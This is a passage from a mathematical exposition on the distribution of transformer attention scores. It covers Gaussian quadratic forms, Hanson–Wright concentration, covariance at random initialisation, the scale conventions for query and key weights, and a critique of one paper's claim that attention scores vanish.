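*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) builds on this fact. Its model uses a single learned query q to look for a few tokens that carry a weak signal in a sequence of Gaussian tokens. In a sequence without the signal, the scores are exactly β‖q‖ times independent standard normal variables, where β is the inverse temperature. Each score depends only on the token's component along q, so the attention weights w₁, …, w_n are independent of the tokens' components perpendicular to q. Given these weights, the perpendicular part of the output is a Gaussian vector whose entries have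 variance w₁² + … + w_n². The argument requires q to be independent of the tokens it is applied to, so Barnfield and colleagues train q on one part of the data and apply it to the rest.

### A matrix between the vectors

Before division by √d_k, the attention score for a query W_Q x and a key W_K y is the bilinear form xᵀMy, where M = W_QᵀW_K. When the query and key come from the same token, y = x and the score is the quadratic form xᵀMx. In this section M is a fixed matrix; random initial weights would add a second source of randomness.

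xᵀMy is the sum of M_ij x_i y_j over all i and j. For independent standard Gaussian x and y, the products x_i y_j have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. So xᵀMy has mean 0, and its variance is the sum of the squared entries of M, which is the squared Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F².

Rotating x and y separately gives a more informative expression. Any matrix is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), followed by stretching along the axes by non-negative factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, followed by another rotation. The factors are the singular values of M. Rotations don't change a Gaussian vector's distribution, so

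xᵀMy = σ₁a₁b₁ + σ₂a₂b₂ + …

where all the a's and b's are independent N(0,1) variables. Every bilinear form in Gaussian vectors is thus a weighted version of the plain dot product. The sum of the σ_i² is ‖M‖_F², and the largest factor σ₁ is the operator norm ‖M‖_op, the most that M can lengthen a unit vector.

In the quadratic form the two vectors are the same, so only the symmetric part A = (M + Mᵀ)/2 matters. Rotating to the eigenvectors of A turns xᵀMx into λ₁g₁² + λ₂g₂² + …, with eigenvalues λ_i and independent standard normals g_i. Each g_i² has mean 1 and variance 2. The mean of the form is therefore the sum of the eigenvalues, which is tr M, and the variance is twice the sum of their squares:

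Var(xᵀMx) = 2‖A‖_F² = ‖M‖_F² + tr(M²)

We can check both formulas on the matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Here xᵀMx = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)². Since x₁ + x₂ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, its square has mean 2 and variance 8. The formulas give the same mean, tr M = 2, and the same variance, ‖M‖_F² + tr(M²) = 6 + 2 = 8. If M is antisymmetric (Mᵀ = −M), then tr(M²) = −‖M‖_F² and the variance is 0, because every term M_ij x_i x_j cancels against M_ji x_j x_i.

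Two different tokens may also be correlated. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) gives the means and covariances of the scores for any set of jointly Gaussian tokens. If corresponding entries of x and y have correlation ρ, the score has mean ρ tr M and variance ‖M‖_F² + ρ² tr(M²). Setting ρ = 0 gives the bilinear case, and ρ = 1 gives the quadratic case. For independent x and y, the paper's formula also implies that xᵀMy, which measures how strongly x attends to y, and yᵀMx, which measures the reverse, have correlation tr(M²)/‖M‖_F². This correlation is 1 if M is symmetric and −1 if M is antisymmetric.

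For random unit vectors u and v, each length in x = ‖x‖u and y = ‖y‖v contributes a factor with mean square d, so removing both lengths divides the variance by d²:

Var(uᵀMv) = ‖M‖_F²/d²

With M equal to the identity this is d/d² = 1/d, the variance of the cosine. The quadratic form uᵀMu has mean tr M/d. Dividing the second moment of xᵀMx by E‖x‖⁴ = d(d+2) and subtracting the squared mean gives its variance:

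Var(uᵀMu) = (‖M‖_F² + tr(M²) − 2(tr M)²/d) / (d(d+2))

For the identity, this variance is zero because uᵀu is always 1. The Gaussian version, ‖x‖², has variance 2d, which comes entirely from the random length of x.

### The Hanson–Wright inequality

The variance gives the typical size of a deviation. To bound rare, large ones, and to cover inputs that aren't Gaussian, the standard tool is the Hanson–Wright inequality. Its modern form is due to Rudelson and Vershynin (2013), in *Hanson-Wright Inequality and Sub-Gaussian Concentration*. Let x have independent entries with mean 0 whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable of scale K. (Precisely, E exp(x_i²/K²) ≤ 2; for standard normal entries K² = 8/3.) Then for every u ≥ 0 and some absolute constant c,

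P(|xᵀMx − E xᵀMx| > u) ≤ 2 exp(−c min( u²/(K⁴‖M‖_F²), u/(K²‖M‖_op) ))

For small u the first term in the minimum is smaller, and the bound falls like a normal tail whose variance is proportional to ‖M‖_F². For large u the second term is smaller, and the bound falls only exponentially, at a rate that depends on ‖M‖_op. These two regimes correspond to two ways that the sum of λ_i g_i² can exceed its mean by u. Many of the g_i² can be a little too large, which has a probability of roughly exp(−u²/(4Σλ_i²)), or the single variable with the largest eigenvalue can be enormous, since the chance that λ₁g₁² exceeds u is roughly exp(−u/(2λ₁)). The second is unlikely for moderate u, but its exponent grows only linearly in u, so it eventually becomes the more likely of the two.

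Ignoring constants, the two regimes meet at u = ‖M‖_F²/‖M‖_op, or about ‖M‖_F/‖M‖_op standard deviations. The square of this second ratio is the stable rank of M, a smoothed count of the directions on which M acts with appreciable strength. A form with stable rank 100 has a Gaussian-type bound out to about ten standard deviations. *Uniform Hanson-Wright type concentration inequalities for unbounded entries via the entropy method* (2018) states the inequality as a bound on the deviation at a given probability, with one term for each regime. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−p), the form exceeds its mean by at most a constant times K²(‖M‖_F √p + ‖M‖_op p).

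The second term uses the operator norm of M, but Hanson and Wright's original papers used the operator norm of the matrix of absolute values |M_ij|, which can be much larger. Rudelson and Vershynin remark that several later applications overlooked this weakness. For example, a 768 × 768 matrix of independent N(0,1) entries has operator norm about 2√768 ≈ 55. The absolute values of its entries have mean 0.8 and cannot cancel, so taking them raises the norm to about 613. The older bound would therefore enter the exponential regime at a deviation about eleven times smaller.

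Rudelson and Vershynin's proof bounds the average of exp(λ xᵀMx) for a parameter λ > 0 and then applies Markov's inequality. The diagonal terms M_ii x_i² are independent, so the proof bounds them separately with a standard inequality for sums. The off-diagonal terms x_i x_j are not independent, because each variable appears in many of them. The proof therefore splits the coordinates at random into two groups and keeps only the products that take one factor from each group. Once the first group is fixed, the remaining expression is a weighted sum of the coordinates in the second group. This step, known as decoupling, loses only a constant factor.

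Ziemann (2025) avoids the splitting in *An Elementary Proof of The Hanson-Wright Inequality*. Suppose M has a zero diagonal, and fix every entry of x except the last. The form then equals b x_d plus terms that don't contain x_d. If the entries are σ²-sub-Gaussian, meaning E exp(λx_i) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for all λ, the average of exp(λb x_d) over x_d is at most exp(λ²b²σ²/2). This bound equals the average of exp(λb g) for a normal variable g of variance σ², so replacing x_d by g cannot decrease the average. Repeating the step for x_(d−1), and so on down to x₁, leaves a form in Gaussian variables only.

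A rotation then turns the Gaussian form into a weighted sum of squares, whose moment generating function at λ is a product of factors (1 − 2λσ²λ_i)^(−1/2). The product is finite only while λ is below about 1/‖M‖_op, and in that range it is at most exp(2λ²σ⁴‖M‖_F²). Markov's inequality gives a tail bound with exponent −λu + 2λ²σ⁴‖M‖_F², which is smallest at a λ proportional to u/‖M‖_F². For moderate u, this λ is within the allowed range, which gives the Gaussian regime. For larger u, it is outside the range, so the best choice is the largest allowed λ, about 1/‖M‖_op, and the exponent becomes linear in u.

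Ziemann's constants are explicit. For a matrix with zero diagonal,

P(|xᵀMx| ≥ u) ≤ 2 exp(−min( u²/(8σ⁴‖M‖_F²), u/(6σ²‖M‖_op) ))

When the matrix has a nonzero diagonal, the constants 8 and 6 become 80 and 24. These improve on earlier constants but are still too loose for some numerical work. For ‖x‖² with Gaussian x, the bound at four standard deviations is 2e^(−0.4) ≈ 1.3, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only at about 5.3 standard deviations.

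The inequality covers bilinear forms too. Stack x and y into one vector of length 2d, and put M/2 and Mᵀ/2 in the off-diagonal blocks of a 2d × 2d matrix. The new matrix has a zero diagonal, a squared Frobenius norm of ‖M‖_F²/2 and an operator norm of ‖M‖_op/2. For Gaussian inputs a direct calculation does better. The average of exp(s xᵀMy) is the product of the factors (1 − σ_i²s²)^(−1/2), and since ln(1/(1−z)) ≤ z/(1−z), its logarithm is at most s²‖M‖_F²/(2(1 − s‖M‖_op)) for 0 ≤ s < 1/‖M‖_op. Choosing s = u/(‖M‖_F² + u‖M‖_op) gives

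P(xᵀMy ≥ u) ≤ exp( −u² / (2(‖M‖_F² + u‖M‖_op)) )

When u is small compared with ‖M‖_F²/‖M‖_op, the exponent has the same leading constant as a true normal tail. For the probability that the plain dot product at d = 64 deviates by more than four standard deviations in either direction, this bound gives 0.0097 and Ziemann's gives 0.037, while the exact probability is 0.00012. The inequality reliably describes how tails scale with M and u, but estimates of actual probabilities should come from the exact distribution.

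### When the scores become Gaussian

The sum σ₁a₁b₁ + σ₂a₂b₂ + … consists of independent terms, so the central limit theorem suggests that it is nearly normal if no single term dominates. The kurtosis makes this precise. Expanding the logarithm of the product of (1 − σ_i²s²)^(−1/2) in powers of s gives

kurtosis of xᵀMy = 3 + 6 (Σσ_i⁴)/(Σσ_i²)²

The sum of the σ_i⁴ is at least σ₁⁴ and at most σ₁² times the sum of the σ_i². The kurtosis therefore exceeds 3 by between 6r⁴ and 6r², where r = ‖M‖_op/‖M‖_F. As d grows, the kurtosis tends to 3 if and only if r tends to 0.

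If the kurtosis of a sequence of quadratic or bilinear forms in Gaussian variables tends to 3, the forms become normal in the limit, which isn't true of random variables in general. This is a case of the fourth moment theorem of Nualart and Peccati, which *Optimal Berry-Esseen rates on the Wiener space* (2011) states for a much wider class, roughly the polynomials of a fixed degree in Gaussian variables. Nourdin and Poly (2012), in *Convergence in law in the second Wiener/Wigner chaos*, recover the degree-two case and describe every other possible limit. Each is a normal variable plus an independent weighted sum of centred chi-squares, λ₁(g₁² − 1) + λ₂(g₂² − 1) + …. So if a few singular values of M keep a fixed share of the total while the others spread out, the spread-out part becomes normal in the limit and the few large ones contribute non-Gaussian terms.

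The condition r → 0 is necessary and sufficient for a normal limit with Gaussian inputs, but not with all others. Bhattacharya, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Distribution of Random Quadratic Forms*, consider independent entries from any distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1. They find a third kind of term in the limit, a normal variable with a random variance. This term appears in x₁(x₂ + … + x_d)/√(d−1), for example, because the scaled sum of the other entries is nearly normal for large d and x₁ multiplies it by a random factor. The ratio r for the matrix of this form is 1/√2 in every dimension, so with Gaussian entries the limit is not normal. If each entry is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, multiplying by x₁ can only change the sign of the sum, and the limit is normal even though r is still 1/√2.

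Xu and colleagues use the norm condition to study attention. They consider all the scores x_iᵀSx_j/√d for a fixed number of jointly Gaussian tokens and a fixed number of weight matrices S. They assume that ‖S‖_op/‖S‖_F tends to 0 and that tr S/√d, tr(SSᵀ)/d and tr(S²)/d approach finite limits, along with the corresponding traces of products of two different weight matrices. They prove that the scores then become jointly Gaussian, with means and covariances that depend only on those traces. The expected value of any reasonable loss that depends on the scores is a function of d² parameters per matrix, but in the limit it depends on only a few numbers.

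The proof uses cumulants, combinations of moments that are all zero beyond the second order only for a normal distribution. The m-th cumulant of these scores is a sum of traces of products of m matrices. After scaling by √d, each trace is at most a constant times the operator norm to the power m − 2 times the squared Frobenius norm. For m ≥ 3, this bound contains at least one factor of the operator norm, which makes the cumulant tend to 0.

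The theorem extends to several layers because second-layer scores expand into forms in the first-layer inputs. If S is a second-layer score matrix and V a first-layer value matrix, the expansion contains terms such as x_iᵀ(VSVᵀ)x_j, weighted by first-layer attention. Products of weight matrices such as VSVᵀ must therefore satisfy the norm condition too. The theorem assumes a fixed number of tokens as d grows, so it doesn't describe the largest score in a row whose length n grows with d.

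In heads with tied weights, S = WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues and its trace is typically of order d, so the mean self-score tr S/√d grows like √d. Xu and colleagues subtract this mean and prove that the remainder has the same Gaussian limit.

### The identity, a random matrix and a rank-one matrix

Three examples show how much the ratio r depends on M.

| M | ‖M‖_F² | ‖M‖_op | Stable rank | Kurtosis over random pairs | At d = 768 |
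|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | d | 1 | d | 3 + 6/d | 3.008 |
| Independent N(0,1) entries | about d² | about 2√d | about d/4 | about 3 + 12/d | 3.016 |
| abᵀ, with a and b unit vectors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

When M is the identity, the quadratic form is the dot product. A random Gaussian matrix has uneven singular values, spread between 0 and about 2√d, which doubles the excess kurtosis relative to the identity but leaves the limit normal. At d = 768, the identity gives a token a score of 768 ± 39 with itself, far above its scores of 0 ± 28 with other tokens. With the random matrix, self-scores have mean tr M, which is typically about √768 ≈ 28 in magnitude, and a standard deviation of about 768, the same as for scores with other tokens. A head with such a matrix therefore has no built-in tendency to attend to tokens that resemble the query.

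The rank-one matrix M = abᵀ gives xᵀMy = (a·x)(b·y), the product of two independent N(0,1) variables. The distribution of this product does not depend on d. Gaunt gives its density as K₀(|z|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function of the second kind. The density has an infinite (though integrable) peak at zero and an exponential tail. About 22% of random pairs score within ±0.1, compared with 8% for a normal variable of the same variance, and 0.65% score beyond ±4, which is a hundred times the normal probability. For unit vectors, the score is a product of two independent cosines, and for large d its distribution has standard deviation 1/d and nearly the same shape.

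Yet for a fixed query x, the rank-one scores over Gaussian keys are exactly normal, with standard deviation |a·x|. For any M, the scores in the row of x have standard deviation ‖Mᵀx‖, and the kurtosis over all pairs exceeds 3 only because this standard deviation varies between queries. Rudelson and Vershynin derive from their inequality that ‖Mᵀx‖ stays within a few multiples of ‖M‖_op of its typical value ‖M‖_F. They also show that the probability that it is below half of ‖M‖_F falls exponentially with the stable rank. This probability is less than 2 in a billion for the identity at d = 64 and 38% for the rank-one matrix. So when the stable rank is high, every query has nearly the same score spread τ, and when it is low, some rows of the attention table are flat and others sharp, depending on how each query aligns with a.

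Heads used in practice lie between these extremes. Xu and colleagues argue that the rank of a head's matrix grows with d when the number of heads is fixed. Many designs instead fix d_k and add heads as d grows, which limits the rank of W_QᵀW_K to d_k. With d_k = 64, the scores have a kurtosis of at least 3 + 6/64, or about 3.09, however large d is. If the 64 singular values are nearly equal, the scores are close to normal, and their spread differs between rows by only about 9%.

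## Gaussian initialisation of query, key and value weights

The last section fixed the matrix between the two vectors and drew the vectors at random. At the start of training, the weights are random instead, and the tokens come from a particular text. Holding the tokens fixed and averaging over the weights gives a short formula for how all the scores in a head vary together. The formula determines the score spread τ of a new network and shows under which conventions the scores vanish as the network gets wider.

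### The covariance of two scores

Let x₁, …, x_n be token vectors with d entries each. An attention head computes the queries q_a = W_Q x_a and the keys k_b = W_K x_b, where W_Q and W_K have d_k rows and d columns. All entries of the two matrices are independent with mean 0, and their standard deviations are ω_Q and ω_K. The score of key b for query a is

s_ab = (q_a · k_b)/√d_k

The r-th entries of two queries, q_a and q_c, are both weighted sums of the entries in the r-th row of W_Q. When we average their product over the random weights, the terms with two different weights vanish, which leaves ω_Q² (x_a·x_c). Entries from different rows are uncorrelated. Likewise, the r-th entries of two keys, k_b and k_e, have average product ω_K² (x_b·x_e).

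Now multiply two scores, s_ab and s_ce. The result is 1/d_k times a double sum over rows r and r′. Since W_Q and W_K are independent, the average of each term is a query average times a key average, and it is zero unless r = r′. That leaves d_k equal terms, so the factor 1/d_k cancels:

E[s_ab s_ce] = ω_Q² ω_K² (x_a·x_c)(x_b·x_e)

Every score has mean 0, so this is also the covariance. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, do this calculation for weights of variance 1/d. The formula is exact at every width and holds for any weights with independent entries of the right mean and variance, whether or not they are Gaussian. The tokens x_a and x_c may belong to different texts, as long as the same network processes both.

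Before attention, transformers usually apply layer normalisation, which centres each token vector and then scales it to length √d (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025, *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*). With tokens of that length, every score has standard deviation ω_Qω_K d. The correlation between s_ab and s_ce is the cosine similarity between the two query tokens times the cosine similarity between the two key tokens.

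The variance does not depend on the head dimension d_k, so a model of width 768 has initial scores of the same typical size with 12 heads of d_k = 64 as with 6 heads of d_k = 128.

### Similar keys and a token's score with itself

Because softmax depends only on differences between scores, the variance of a difference is often more useful than the variance of a score. For two keys b and e in the row of query a, the formula gives

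Var(s_ab − s_ae) = ω_Q² ω_K² ‖x_a‖² ‖x_b − x_e‖²

Suppose the scores have standard deviation 1. The difference between the scores of two orthogonal keys then has standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41, and a difference of that size makes one attention weight 4.1 times the other. For two keys with cosine similarity 0.9, the standard deviation is only 0.45 and the ratio is 1.6. A newly initialised head therefore gives similar tokens similar weights, whatever the query. Two identical tokens get identical weights if nothing marks their positions.

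If every pair of keys in a row has the same cosine t, each score is the sum of a part common to the whole row and an independent part. The common part cancels in softmax. The spread that remains is τ = ω_Qω_K d √(1−t), which for t = 0.5 is 29% smaller than for orthogonal tokens. (The critical scale that Giorlandino and Goldt derive for selective attention depends on the similarity of the tokens for this reason.)

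Many current models mark positions with rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, points out that these rotations leave the distribution of a single score unchanged at initialisation, because random queries and keys have no preferred direction. The rotations do change the correlations between scores. If we repeat the covariance calculation with them included, the covariance of two scores in the same row is multiplied by the average of cos(θ_mΔ) over the d_k/2 rotation speeds θ_m, where Δ is the distance between the two keys. With d_k = 64 and the rotation speeds of Qwen2-0.5B, which run from 1 radian per position down to about a millionth, this factor is 0.97 for neighbouring positions and 0.47 for positions 1,000 apart. The scores of a word that occurs twice in a long text are therefore correlated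 but not identical.

When W_Q and W_K are independent, a token's score with itself has the same mean and standard deviation as its other scores, as with the random matrix in the last section. If the weights are tied, so that W_Q = W_K, a token's query and key are the same vector and its score with itself is ‖q_a‖²/√d_k. For weights of variance 1/d and tokens of length √d, this self-score has mean √d_k and standard deviation √2, which is 8 ± 1.4 at d_k = 64, while scores with orthogonal tokens are still 0 ± 1. Among 1,000 nearly orthogonal tokens, a token with a self-score of 8 places about 64% of its attention on itself.

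### The random scale of a row at finite d_k

The covariance alone doesn't determine the distribution of the scores. To find it, draw W_Q first and treat it as fixed. If the key weights are Gaussian, the scores in the row of query a are exactly jointly normal, with covariances ω_K² (x_b·x_e) ‖q_a‖²/d_k. The only quantity here that depends on W_Q is the length of the query. Its square is ω_Q²‖x_a‖² times a chi-square variable with d_k degrees of freedom. The whole row is therefore a set of normal scores with the covariances found above, multiplied by one random number

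R_a = √(χ²/d_k)

which varies as much as the length of a Gaussian vector with d_k entries, by a fraction of about 1/√(2d_k). At d_k = 64, R_a lies between 0.83 and 1.17 for 95% of weight draws. Consider a key that is two standard deviations above an average key under the nominal spread τ = 1. Its weight is 7.4 times the average key's when R_a = 1, but 5.2 times at the lower end of that range and 10.4 times at the upper end. At d_k = 128 the fluctuation falls to 6.3%.

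The scores of orthogonal keys are thus uncorrelated but not independent, since one large score makes it more likely that R_a is large and that the other scores are also large in magnitude. Averaging over R_a raises the kurtosis of a single score to 3 + 6/d_k, the same as for the dot product of two Gaussian vectors. A network, trained or not, has only one set of weights, but a long row of nearly orthogonal tokens shows the distribution directly, because its scores are nearly independent given the query. Their standard deviation across the row is close to R_a times τ.

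As d_k grows, R_a tends to 1 and the entire n × n table of scores becomes jointly Gaussian. The covariance formula is then a complete description, and it has a convenient structure. Let Σ be the matrix of all inner products x_a·x_b divided by d, and let L be its Cholesky factor, a lower-triangular matrix with LLᵀ = Σ. Davidovich and Ringel generate a whole score table, for weights of variance 1/d, as

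S = L U Lᵀ

where U is an n × n matrix of independent N(0,1) numbers. This takes about n³ operations. Factoring the full covariance matrix of n² scores would take about n⁶, which for 1,000 tokens is a billion times as many.

### Dividing by √d_k or by d_k

Dividing the inner products by d_k instead of √d_k shrinks every score by a further factor of √d_k, so the standard deviation becomes ω_Qω_K d/√d_k. With weights of variance 1/d, this is 1/√d_k, the same spread as for plain cosines. For a fixed number of keys n, the scores tend to zero as the head gets wider, and the attention weights all tend to 1/n.

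As the width of many kinds of network layer goes to infinity, their outputs at initialisation become Gaussian, which makes the network much easier to analyse. Greg Yang obtained such a limit for attention in 2019 by dividing the scores by d_k. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) examined a drawback of this scaling. When the query and key weights are independent, the layer only averages over all positions, so the limit describes a network that does not select among them.

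Hron and colleagues considered tying W_Q and W_K as a remedy. The score of two tokens then converges to x_a·x_b/d, which is their cosine if the tokens have length √d. They expected a token to give itself a large weight, but the effect is modest. A token's cosine is 1 with itself and 0 with orthogonal tokens, and softmax turns this gap into a weight ratio of e ≈ 2.7. A token therefore gives itself 23% of its attention among 10 orthogonal tokens and 0.3% among 1,000. Under the usual division by √d_k, tying the weights gives a much larger gap of √d_k.

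Hron and colleagues also proved that no fixed set of attention weights can reproduce a convolution in the infinite-width limit. To compare two image patches, a wide random convolution matches each pixel of one patch only with the pixel at the same place in the other, whereas fixed attention weights also match pixels at different places. Random attention weights can avoid this if each head puts all its weight on one randomly chosen place in the patch, because the average over many heads then contains only the matching pairs. Dividing the scores by √d_k keeps the weights random at any width, so reproducing a convolution remains possible, but the scores would need a distribution other than the Gaussian one of a new network.

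Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, simulated both scalings for four tokens at width 256. The histogram of one score matched the predicted normal distribution when they divided by the square root of the width, and the scores clustered tightly around zero when they divided by the width itself. Their weights had variance 1/256 and their token entries had variance 1, so the formula gives standard deviations of 1 for the first scaling and 1/16 for the second.

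### Value weights and the distribution of the output

The value matrix W_V doesn't appear in the scores. Doubling all its entries leaves every attention weight unchanged and doubles the output of the head. To see what else it does, write the output for query a as the sum of w_ab v_b over all keys, where v_b = W_V x_b, and let ω_V be the standard deviation of the entries of W_V. Given the attention weights, each entry of the output is normal with mean 0. For nearly orthogonal tokens of length √d, its variance is

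ω_V² d (w_a1² + … + w_an²)

The sum in brackets is one divided by the effective number of keys. With d = 768, ω_V = 0.02 and nearly uniform attention over 1,000 tokens, an output entry has standard deviation 0.018, compared with 1 for an entry of the normalised token.

Giorlandino and Goldt extend this to long sequences of tokens that resemble each other. Let q be the average squared length of a token divided by d, and p the average inner product of two different tokens divided by d. After attention, the corresponding quantities are ω_V² d (p + (q − p)Y) and ω_V² d p, where Y is the average sum of squared attention weights. The ratio of the second to the first is the average cosine between outputs, and it doesn't depend on ω_V, the scale of the value weights. That scale does matter once the network adds the output back to the original token, because it sets the relative size of the two, and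 the effects build up over many layers.

The variance of the output depends on the attention weights, which are random. In the three-key example from the start, the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 have a sum of squares of 0.51. Uniform weights would give 0.33, and the weights 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003 give 0.96. With ω_V² d = 1, the output entries therefore have standard deviations of 0.71, 0.58 and 0.98, respectively. Averaged over all weight draws, the output follows a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, which isn't itself normal.

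Increasing d doesn't remove this effect. The table of scores has n × n entries however wide the network is, so its randomness doesn't average out. All entries of one output vector also share the same attention weights, so they tend to be large or small in magnitude together, even though they are uncorrelated. Hron and colleagues identified this dependence as the reason that the standard proofs of a Gaussian limit fail for attention. They simulated a layer at d = 1,000 and compared the output with a Gaussian curve of the same mean and variance. The output of a single head clearly departed from the curve, while that of 100 heads followed it closely.

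How far a single head's output departs from normal depends on how much the sum of squared attention weights varies. With two orthogonal keys, this sum ranges only from 1/2 to 1, and at τ = 1 numerical integration gives an output entry a kurtosis of 3.12, close to the normal value of 3. With n keys, the sum can range from 1/n to 1, which allows much heavier tails. A single output entry becomes normal at both extremes of τ, because the variance becomes the same for every row. It approaches 1/n (in units of ω_V² d) as τ approaches 0 and the weights become uniform, and it approaches 1 as τ grows large and each row copies a single value.

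Heads have independent weights, so if the layer sums H of them and divides by √H, the output's variance given the scores is the mean of H independent values. The output's excess kurtosis is then 1/H times that of a single head, so in the two-key example it falls from 0.12 to 0.01 with 12 heads. Hron and colleagues proved that the output becomes exactly Gaussian when the number of heads and the head dimension both go to infinity.

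Models have a limited number of heads, however, typically 1 to 128 according to Sakai and colleagues. They found the exact limit for a fixed number of heads under the standard scaling. As the width grows, the scores converge to a Gaussian vector with the covariance derived above and become independent of the value vectors. Given the scores, the output is Gaussian. The scores and values come from the same tokens, but they become independent because each score sums contributions from every coordinate of the query and key, so in a wide network it barely depends on any single output coordinate.

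The simulations used four tokens and 50,000 draws for each distribution. With two heads, the gap between the simulated output distribution and the predicted limit shrank steadily as the width rose from 16 to 64, 256 and 1,024. At width 256, the histograms matched the predicted curves with both 1 head and 256 heads. This is a harder test than varying the width, because the theorem assumes that the number of heads stays fixed while the width grows.

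These experiments gave every head the full width of the model, whereas a normal transformer divides the width among the heads. Sakai and colleagues therefore also held the head dimension at 64 while raising the width from 64 to 1,024 and the number of heads from 1 to 16. The simulated outputs again stayed close to the predicted curves. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, and the prediction can't be exact, because with d_k = 64 the scores have a kurtosis of 3.09 at any width. The difference from a Gaussian's kurtosis of 3 is hard to see in a plot of the output density.

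### The score spread under common initialisations

For nearly orthogonal tokens of length √d, the score spread is τ = ω_Qω_K d. Software and papers use several conventions for the weights, which give quite different values of τ.

| Weights | Variance of one entry | τ | At d = 768 | At d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 d | 0.31 | 1.64 |
| PyTorch default for a linear layer | 1/(3d) | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
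| Variance 1/d | 1/d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance 2/d | 2/d | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first row has been a common choice for language models since GPT-2. Its standard deviation doesn't change with the width of the model, so τ grows in proportion to d. τ is 0.31 for the smallest GPT-2 model, reaches 1 at d = 2,500, and would be 4.9 at d = 12,288, the width of GPT-3, which has 96 heads of dimension 128. Copying the value 0.02 from a small model into a large one therefore changes the initial attention pattern, even with the division by √d_k.

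The second row comes from the documentation of PyTorch, a deep-learning library. A linear layer with d inputs draws its weights uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d. A uniform variable on (−c, c) has variance c²/3, so each weight has variance 1/(3d) and τ = 1/3 at every width. The covariance formula also applies to these weights, although they aren't Gaussian. The layer can add a random bias to each output, drawn from the same distribution as the weights. This is equivalent to giving each token an extra entry equal to 1, which changes a squared length of d to d + 1 and has no practical effect.

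Theoretical papers tend to use the variance in the third row, 1/d. Davidovich and Ringel use it, as do Hron and colleagues and Sakai and colleagues when they set their scale parameters to 1. The variance 2/d is the Kaiming initialisation, designed for layers followed by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The factor of two compensates for the half of the signal that the ReLU removes. No ReLU follows the query and key matrices, so there the factor only doubles τ.

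All these values assume tokens of length √d and can change by orders of magnitude without layer normalisation. For tokens of length 1 and weights of variance 1/d, the spread τ is 1/d, or 0.0013 at d = 768. If the entries of the tokens and the weights all have standard deviation 0.02, a token's squared length is about 0.31 at d = 768 and τ is 0.00012.

### Testing a claim that the scores vanish

This formula provides a test of Chowdhury's claim that attention is uniform at initialisation because the scores tend to zero as d_k grows. Chowdhury uses this claim to explain the neglect of the middle of long inputs. The argument assumes that the weight entries have size of order 1/√d_k, which Chowdhury describes as standard Kaiming or Xavier scaling, and that the layer divides by √d_k. It doesn't specify the length of the token vectors.

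Under these assumptions ω_Qω_K is about 1/d_k, and the standard deviation of a score is ‖x_a‖‖x_b‖/d_k. If the token length stays fixed as d_k grows, the scores tend to zero. If the tokens have length √d, the standard deviation is d/d_k, which is the number of heads in a standard design. Chowdhury's main experiments use Qwen2-0.5B, which has d = 896 and 14 heads, so these assumptions would give a standard deviation of 14. The usual form of Kaiming scaling depends on the number of inputs, d, and gives a standard deviation of 1 or 2, as in the table. Xavier scaling sets the variance to 2 divided by the sum of the numbers of inputs and outputs, which gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for a separate 64 × 896 matrix in each head. With tokens of length √d, the scores don't tend to zero under any of these scalings.

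Qwen2 rescales its tokens with RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalisation. Chowdhury omits this step from the simplified model because it multiplies every token by a factor that doesn't depend on position. This reasoning works for the values, where the factor only changes the overall size of the output. But each score scales with the lengths of two tokens, and without the factor the scores vanish.

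Chowdhury also uses the claim to ignore one of the two ways a token can influence the output. Changing x_b changes the value v_b, and it also changes the score s_ab and therefore the attention weights. For a single output entry z, the derivative through the value is w_ab times a row of W_V, whose length is about ω_V√d. The derivative through the score is w_ab(v_b − z) times the derivative of s_ab with respect to x_b, where v_b now stands for the matching entry of the value vector. That entry has typical size ω_V√d, and z is small when attention is spread over many keys. The derivative of s_ab is W_Kᵀq_a/√d_k, whose length is about ω_Qω_K d = τ. The influence through the scores is therefore about τ times the influence through the values. If the Qwen2 weights have standard deviation 0.02, τ is 0.36, and the score effect that Chowdhury ignores is about a third as large as the value effect.

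The error seems to have little effect on the paper's main result. Both influences are proportional to w_ab, so ignoring one of them changes the size of the predicted curve more than its dependence on position. Chowdhury measured the full derivative in a randomly initialised 24-layer Qwen2 network with 2,048 tokens. The predicted and measured influences had a rank correlation of 0.99 across positions.

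## Why concentrated scores give nearly uniform attention

Under the common initialisations, the scores in a new attention head have a spread τ between about 0.3 and 2. The spread is far smaller when a layer uses plain cosines as scores in high dimension. How evenly softmax divides its weight depends on τ and the number of keys n, and simple formulas cover most of the range.

### The expansion for small scores

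Let s̄ be the mean score in a row and δ_j = s_j − s̄ the deviation of key j from it. The weights depend only on the deviations. When these are small, exp(δ_j) is about 1 + δ_j. The deviations add up to zero, so the denominator is about n, and

w_j ≈ (1/n)(1 + s_j − s̄)

For the scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the linear approximation gives weights of 0.367, 0.333 and 0.300, and the exact weights are 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, it gives 0.667, 0.333 and 0. The last two are badly wrong, since the exact weights for those keys are 0.245 and 0.090. If no score differs from the mean by more than a small number M, the relative error is of order M².

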